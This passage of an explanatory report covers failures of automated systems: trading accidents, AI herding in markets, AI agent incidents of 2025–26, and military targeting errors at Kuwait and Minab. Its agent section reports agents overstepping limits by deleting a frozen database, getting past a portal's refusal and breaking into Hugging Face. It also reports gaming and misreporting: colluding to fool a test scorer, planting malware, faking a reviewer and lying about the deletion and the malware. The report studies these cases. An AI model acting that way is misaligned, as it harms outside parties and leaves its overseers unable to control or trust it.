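The failure at Knight came from one broken program. A second technician could have found the missing update, and an automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the router early. In the flash crash, the main programs did what their owners designed them to do. The sale program followed the volume, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the safety stops worked. Each program could have passed all its owner's tests, because the problem appeared only when the programs traded together. No firm could have tested for that, since none had access to the others' programs.

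A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far, can help with both problems because it works even when nobody knows the cause. US exchanges adopted a market-wide one after the 1987 crash. It didn't trigger in 2010 because it required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and the index fell about 9% at its worst. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares and later lowered the market-wide threshold to 7%. The market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic.

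Circuit breakers can also worsen a sell-off. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it closed the market early on two days. Investors who expected a halt apparently rushed to sell before it came. A breaker that covers only one market can push the selling into others.

### Why neither accident became a catastrophe

Both accidents fell far short of a catastrophe, partly because exchanges could pause the market and Knight could disconnect its router without hurting anyone. Exchanges also reversed some of the damage by cancelling trades. In 2010 they had a clear standard for which trades to cancel, because they could compare each trade with prices from a few minutes earlier. In 2012 the exchanges did much less for Knight, cancelling trades in only six stocks.

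The losses were also mostly financial, and much of the money went to other parties. The SEC noted that Knight's trades gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. Knight survived with emergency funding from investors and merged with another firm the following year.

Either failure could have caused wider financial damage in other circumstances. If the flash crash had come minutes before the market closed, lenders might have used the false prices to demand more collateral, which would have forced more sales the next day. If Knight had been a large bank with many creditors, its losses could have spread to them. Even then, governments and central banks would have had days to respond, and a financial crisis would kill people on a large scale only if it interrupted payments or the supply of goods for a long time.

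A power grid is harder to stop safely than a stock market. Supply and demand must match at every moment, so pausing the grid means causing a blackout. Nobody can cancel a blackout afterwards, and restarting a large grid can take days. The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada involved both a faulty program and harmful interactions between protective devices. A software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't notice that they were losing power lines. Protective devices then disconnected more lines and power plants, largely as engineers had intended, and about 50 million people lost power. Most had it back within two days. An outage of several weeks would be far more dangerous because water pumps, hospitals and food supplies depend on electricity.

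War has no equivalent of an exchange with authority over both sides. A commander can stop only one side's weapons, and may refuse to if the enemy's are still firing, and nobody can reverse a death. If automated forces react to each other and escalate a clash that neither government wanted, each may believe the other intended it, because the two sides have no agreed record of what was a mistake. Many military decisions take much longer than a trade, which gives people more time to intervene, but only if they don't give that time up.

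### AI traders that behave alike

Central banks now worry that AI could make programs from different firms act alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) described how many firms could rely on the same few models or data sets, or independently develop very similar models. They would then hold similar investments and sell them at the same time in a crisis. Firms that had borrowed to invest would have to sell as prices fell, which would push prices down further.

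A standard formula shows why similarity matters more than the number of traders. Suppose N programs each have a chance p of selling on a given day, and r is the correlation between any two of their decisions. The share that sells varies from day to day with a standard deviation of

√(p × (1 − p) × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r))

If each of 1,000 programs has a 10% chance of selling on a given day and their decisions are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the share that sells is about 1 percentage point, so between 70 and 130 programs sell on nearly every day. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 13 points, and on some days several hundred sell at once. A million programs with the same correlation would be just as unstable, because adding programs does little to average out correlated selling.

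There is still little evidence that AI traders would be this similar. The Bank cited outreach by the International Monetary Fund in which people named herding and market concentration as the top risk of generative AI in capital markets, but this was a record of opinions. The Bank also noted that AI could make markets steadier by helping firms manage risk or giving investors more varied portfolios.

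Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank paper that simulated a run on a mutual fund with two kinds of AI. Programs that learned by trial and error tended to all stay or all withdraw, and sometimes they all withdrew when the fund's condition did not justify it. Agents based on large language models were less prone to panic withdrawals, but they made different predictions about what the others would do, so only some of them withdrew, in ways that were hard to predict. If real agents behave like this, using language models would not automatically produce herding, though a simulated fund is much simpler than a market.

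The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is running a larger test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, uses language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The three institutions plan to compare the agents with rule-based programs, find out what makes the agents act alike and see whether they amplify a crisis.

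AI agents also do little trading so far. A survey of 196 British financial firms, published in October 2026, found that 80% used AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships firms reported. Relying on the same few suppliers could become a shared source of error, but much of that AI does office work and coding. The survey's figures for agents also leave out older machine-learning methods, which the Bank of England says trading firms already use to tune their programs.

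Investors can herd into the same trades without AI making the decisions. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports the Bank's finding that forced selling and the unwinding of overstretched positions amplified a fall in AI shares in July 2026, though this did not spread to core markets. If AI makes herding worse, it may be hard to measure by how much.

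The Bank's warnings have nevertheless become more urgent. In April 2026 its deputy governor, Breeden, told Parliament that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In a speech at Sintra, Portugal, that summer, she said that having a person check every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even if each one worked as intended, which is the mechanism of the flash crash.

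The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" as a possible safeguard for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that cut off one firm's program would have saved Knight most of its losses. But it could do harm in a crash like the one in 2010, when firms' own safety stops removed buyers from the market while selling continued. If many AI traders are buying as well as selling, regulators may need to pause the whole market before switching any of them off.

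## AI agents that went beyond their instructions in 2025 and 2026

The faulty program at Knight Capital could only send orders to exchanges. An AI agent can go wrong in many more ways, because its operator sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps and tools. In four incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, agents caused or tried to cause harm that nobody had asked for. These incidents count as accidents because no person intended the harm, although some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules.

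### A deleted database and a breached portal

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application by giving plain-English instructions to Replit's coding agent. The agent could write code, run it and change the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but on the ninth day of the project it deleted the data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent confirmed the deletion and wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results. It also told him that the data could not be recovered, which was false, and Lemkin restored the database himself.

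The agent's mention of panic is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. The instruction failed to protect the data because the freeze existed only as words in a chat, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes would damage only a copy.

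The next agent had the even more harmless task of finding information about public spending on medicines. On 18 June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, it tried a statistics portal where Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, gives researchers aggregate figures on healthcare use. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got past the block. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it apparently also wrote files to an internal server, though their contents are not publicly known.

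The portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, as Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair.

The slow discovery was more worrying. Australian government systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and took another 30 days to tell the government, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent that time validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the agent had damaged something, Australian officials would not have known for 84 days unless they had noticed the damage themselves.

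### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied about 1,300 agent transcripts.

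On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

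OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them eventually used the resulting message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

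About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July, looking for private data that might reveal how the scorer worked. By early the next morning they had reached private database records and code. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the agents also compromised accounts on four other online services.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not using, so they could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

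OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by earlier agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. Its staff investigated, paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy of the system. The move erased messages that those agents had left for one another, but the new agents had a message board running a day after the tests restarted. The attack slowed on 12 July mainly because many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

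### A British test that reached real developers

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. AISI did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

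In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations, tried to get into the simulated network through a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches. It submitted a code change containing hidden malware, created a fake reviewer to vouch for it and emailed the developers, pressing them to approve it. When another user flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have corrected a mistake.

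The project's maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people being vigilant. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

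### Why the agents did it

One explanation is that people gave the agents the wrong goal, which AI researchers call goal misspecification. A system pursues an objective that differs from what its designers want, often because they have rewarded something easy to measure. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets, and scored more than human players without finishing the race. In ExploitGym, the designers wanted to measure a particular hacking skill, but the agents tried to get a pass from the scorer. In a number of AISI's runs, AISI's faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task.

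Impossible tasks are a strong temptation to cheat. Suppose an agent has a chance h of succeeding within the rules and a chance c of succeeding by breaking one, and w is the weight it gives to the rule, on the same scale. It breaks the rule if

c − h > w

Suppose an agent will break a rule only if cheating raises its chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding honestly and a 70% chance by cheating, it will follow the rule. If the task is impossible without cheating, the gain rises to 70 points and the same agent will break the rule. Giving agents tasks they can complete honestly would therefore prevent many violations, even if the agents cared no more about rules. It would not prevent all of them, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

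A low w is roughly what people mean by over-persistence. It seems to fit the Medicare case best, because the agent could have reported that the figures were unavailable. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". AISI also listed persistence among the causes of its incident. This explanation can become circular if the only evidence that an agent is too persistent is that it did not stop. It is more useful if developers can trace the habit to training, for instance if the rewards for finishing a task outweighed any penalty for crossing a limit.

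METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the scorer for their test, although some reports say that they did it to steal the answers. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and because the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

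The agents' interest in this information came from the misspecified goal. They sought it in order to pass the test, so it would be misleading to call the interest curiosity. Nor does it obviously explain the other cases. Lemkin's agent, for instance, was working for a customer and had no test to pass.

The agents may also not have realised that their targets were real. This explanation is most convincing for four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

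That explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5. During AISI's test, the model wrote that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

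In some replays, the researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model invented bad reasons to think that the targets were simulated, but never bad reasons to think that they were real. If it had simply been confused, it should sometimes have made the opposite mistake. AISI called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let the model carry on.

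At Hugging Face, many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally had some effect. When one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that had considered it.

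The agents in the two hacking tests behaved as they did mostly because they had little regard for limits and were given tasks they could not complete honestly. Their mistaken belief that the target was not real probably made some attacks easier to justify, but that belief can't be the main cause if correcting it made no difference.

### How often agents misbehave

Estimates of how often AI agents go beyond their instructions vary greatly, mainly because researchers count different things. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, nine involving Mythos 5 and one involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for serious incidents, first in hacking tests where it thought Claude could have had internet access and then much more widely.

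| Setting | Runs or transcripts | Incidents | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| Anthropic's first scan | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

Neither extreme describes ordinary use. AISI had removed the filters and set a hard task, and some of its agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also counted lesser actions, not just serious ones. Anthropic's wider scan included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude probably had no way to reach an outside system. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review. An AI did that review, so it may have missed some incidents.

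Agents' behaviour can also change sharply with the situation, which an average doesn't show. About 700 of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents attacked Hugging Face, a few percent at most. But among 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began growing quickly, more than 90% joined in. They had similar tasks, read the same messages and were mostly copies of one model, so they failed together, much as similar trading programs might all sell at once.

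When Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from a point partway through, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models behave well only when they recognise a test, the low rates are weak evidence of how they would behave in real work.

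Other tests have been reassuring, so agents' reliability can evidently vary by setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by any of the four leading models it tested.

Even a low rate of serious incidents matters if people use agents heavily enough. A company that ran a million tasks a day would have a serious incident about every four months at a rate of one per 120 million tasks, and about 21 a day at a rate of one per 47,000.

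### What would have made the harm catastrophic

None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, but one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called that attack a major warning shot. The same behaviour could have done far more harm if the agents had had more dangerous access.

The Medicare agent treated a refusal as an obstacle. That refusal protected files on a statistics website, but in a chemical plant a refusal may come from an interlock, a device that stops a valve from opening when the pressure is too high. If an agent running the plant were told to raise output and got past the interlock in the same way, it could release toxic gas over a city. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, killed thousands of people after several of the plant's safety systems had failed or were out of use.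 An agent could cause a similar disaster only if it controlled the equipment itself and the plant lacked mechanical safeguards that software cannot override.

A mistake like the Replit agent's could kill many people only if it hit a system that many hospitals or power companies share and also destroyed the backups. Lemkin lost little because he could restore his data. A hospital that loses its drug records can work from paper for a while, but a long nationwide outage would be much more dangerous.

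Mythos 5 could have done the most damage through software that many organisations install automatically. In 2024 an unknown attacker gained the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, and hid a backdoor in two releases. An engineer found it by chance before it had spread widely. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gave some idea of the possible scale that same year, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment. Most of the computers were working again within about a week, so even this fell well short of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would probably require damage that technicians could not repair quickly.

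At Hugging Face, one agent obtained a credential that would have let it restart or delete the company's machines. It chose not to do so, citing the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen access. If the agents had reached a cloud provider that hospitals and power companies rely on, a similar choice could have affected millions of people. About 700 agents were sharing what they found, and any one of them could have caused the harm by deciding that deleting a few machines might help it pass the test. Most might well have held back, and the agents had no apparent wish to destroy anything.

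## Military targeting errors: Patriot missiles in 2003 and the Minab school in 2026

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 did their damage through computers alone, but armed forces also use software to help choose targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles. In 2026 American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab after an AI-enabled planning system had recommended the site. The Patriot system was largely automated and left its crews about a minute to overrule it, while the software used at Minab only made recommendations, which people had days to check.

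### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The computer recognised these partly by their flight path and partly because they did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer it automatically with a code.

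On 22 March 2003, the crew of a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why the Patriot system mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile. The system's criteria for identifying such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado also failed to answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

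The crew had little means of checking the computer's classification. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code as well as the encrypted one, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into the battery. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

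The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery had no direct link to headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves and followed their rules of engagement.

The second shootdown involved more automation. The Register (2004) reported that two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre later wrote that the battery was in an automatic firing mode and launched when an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, without a separate order to fire.

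The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so two wrong shootdowns is an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000 flights. But because real missiles were so rare, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every four or five missiles it engaged. The rarity of real attacks is also why false missile alarms outnumber them.

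The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to consider each target. It recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the armed forces had never properly fixed it.

Giving the operators more control would have helped only if they could use it well. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

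### How the Minab school stayed on a target list

The mistake that led to the Minab strike dated from years before the war. American intelligence had listed a compound in the city as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Part of the compound later became a primary school. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

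At least one American analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark about them into a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a story by Bloomberg reporters. The tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never received the information. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

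Most of what is public about the next steps comes from a longer Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Its main sources are officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They said that in late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left planners less time to choose targets. The school, still classified as a military site, went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

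Maven, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir, merges more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders and helps them plan strikes. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. According to the same officials, some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This automation bias was especially risky because the software may never have checked for such problems.

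Target approval normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. The same wrong record apparently undermined every review.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have checked other sources, since their work includes mapping the civilians around a target. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams of these specialists by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

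American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168.

### Who or what was at fault

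Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' account, since Maven did not create the false classification. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. A similar check before the war might have saved the school, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon ever asked for one.

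Former officers also blamed people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which drew on interviews with them and with people familiar with the bombing campaign. According to the article, analysts failed to notice the changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, the article argued, because even an internet search could have revealed it. The article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg described the inquiry's findings about overreliance on Maven. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026), which Bloomberg's account does not contradict.

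The two sides' explanations are largely compatible. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it, and Maven then helped them act on it quickly. The United States might have hit the school even without Maven, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on its list of targets. But a slower campaign would have given staff more chances to look at a recent photograph.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected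 the findings.

Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness", meaning that it aimed at the building and took an unjustified risk that the building was civilian. That is different from wanting to kill children, so the strike could be both an accident and a war crime.

Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that the mission found the United States had also relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other coverage of the findings does not mention this. If it is correct, the outdated database was not the only reason for the strike.

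### More targets and less time to check them

A low error rate can still produce many wrong strikes. If 2% of 1,000 targets are wrong and nobody catches the mistakes, there will be 20 wrong strikes. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has published the true rate for the Iran campaign. To have an even chance of striking 1,000 targets without a mistake, the military would need an error rate of about 0.07%, assuming errors are independent.

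Speed makes this worse by reducing the time for checks:

checking time per target = R × h ÷ N

Here R is the number of reviewers, h is the hours each works per day, and N is the number of targets per day. According to TechYes, an American official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the technology had taken the United States from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with language models. Suppose 50 reviewers each work eight hours a day, 2% of the proposed targets are wrong, and each hour of checking halves the remaining errors.

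| Targets a day | Wrong targets proposed | Checking time per target | Wrong strikes after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 24 minutes | 15 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 5 minutes | 95 |

Under these assumptions, going from 100 targets a day to 1,000 produces about 120 times as many wrong strikes, because there are ten times as many mistakes and a tenth of the time to check each target. Cutting staff also reduces the time for each target. If Central Command's ten civilian-harm specialists had spent five ten-hour days on 1,000 targets, they would have had half an hour for each, while the one remaining specialist would have had three minutes.

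The model is based on the assumption that extra time helps. At Minab, another hour of checking the same database would not have helped, but a recent satellite image might have been enough to catch the error in five minutes.

If the number of targets had stayed the same, staff could have used the hours Maven saved to examine each one more closely. US commanders instead used the speed to hit more targets at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the school was a fixed building on a list drawn up in advance. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is not comparable to acting quickly under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

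The Minab strike was a terrible loss of life but far from a catastrophe in the sense of mass death. Even 20 equally deadly mistaken strikes would have killed about 3,100 people. The death toll from such errors is limited partly because a Tomahawk costs around $2 million and hits one place, and partly because people have to approve and launch each strike. Cheap weapons that choose their own targets would remove both limits.

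### Drone swarms

Ukraine already makes several million drones a year. Most attack drones still need a pilot, so the number of trained pilots limits how many can attack at once. In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another under a single order, so with enough autonomy, one commander could send out 10,000 of them.

A mistake in that order or in the recognition software would affect the whole swarm. An officer might draw the target area too wide and include a village, or the software might classify anyone carrying a long tool as a soldier. Human soldiers sent to the same village would notice different things, and some would probably hold their fire, but thousands of copies of one program would tend to misclassify the same people.

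Criminal orders raise a similar problem. If 1,000 soldiers are ordered to massacre civilians and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing, about 300 will refuse, and they may stop the others or report the crime. If 1,000 drones run the same program, which has a 30% chance of rejecting the order, the average number of refusals is still 300, but there is a 70% chance that no drone refuses. A government using drones would also need far fewer willing accomplices to carry out a massacre.

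A commander also could not always call the swarm back. Armies want autonomous drones partly because jamming can cut the link to a pilot. A drone that can continue its attack without that link may also miss an order to stop. Designers could reduce the danger by making drones abandon an attack after a fixed time or outside a fixed area, but this works only if the operator wants these limits and sets them correctly.

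A swarm could cause mass death, but it would have to be very large. If half the drones each killed one person, killing a million people would take two million drones. Small drones have short ranges, so someone would have to transport them close to their victims, and bad weather, jamming and nets would stop many. An attack that killed thousands would be much easier for governments and others to organise. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

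### How much autonomy weapons have now

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that, according to campaigners, drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not adopted them widely. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they left the final decision to strike to a human operator. But these companies have an interest in appearing responsible, and outsiders often can't tell how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

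They also have a practical reason to keep an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of the companies, Aero Center, said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. AI has improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. They also don't explain Minab, where the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen.

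### Whether such weapons could save civilians

Autonomous weapons might also kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and its operators can risk losing it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait thought a missile was coming straight at them. If the battery had been unmanned, the army could have programmed it to wait and accepted the risk of losing some equipment. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers.

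Minab provides some support for this view. Software that compared the target list with public maps could have flagged the school for human review, and in June the Pentagon announced an effort to use AI agents for this kind of check. But this supports using AI to check targets, which an army can do without letting AI choose them.

The comparison with cars also has a weakness, because a safer car does not usually lead people to drive ten times as far. If autonomous targeting halved the error rate but armies struck ten times as many targets, they would make five times as many wrong strikes. Car companies and regulators can compare crash rates over millions of miles, while armed forces control most of the evidence about their own mistakes. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the Minab findings until after the midterm elections.

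### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

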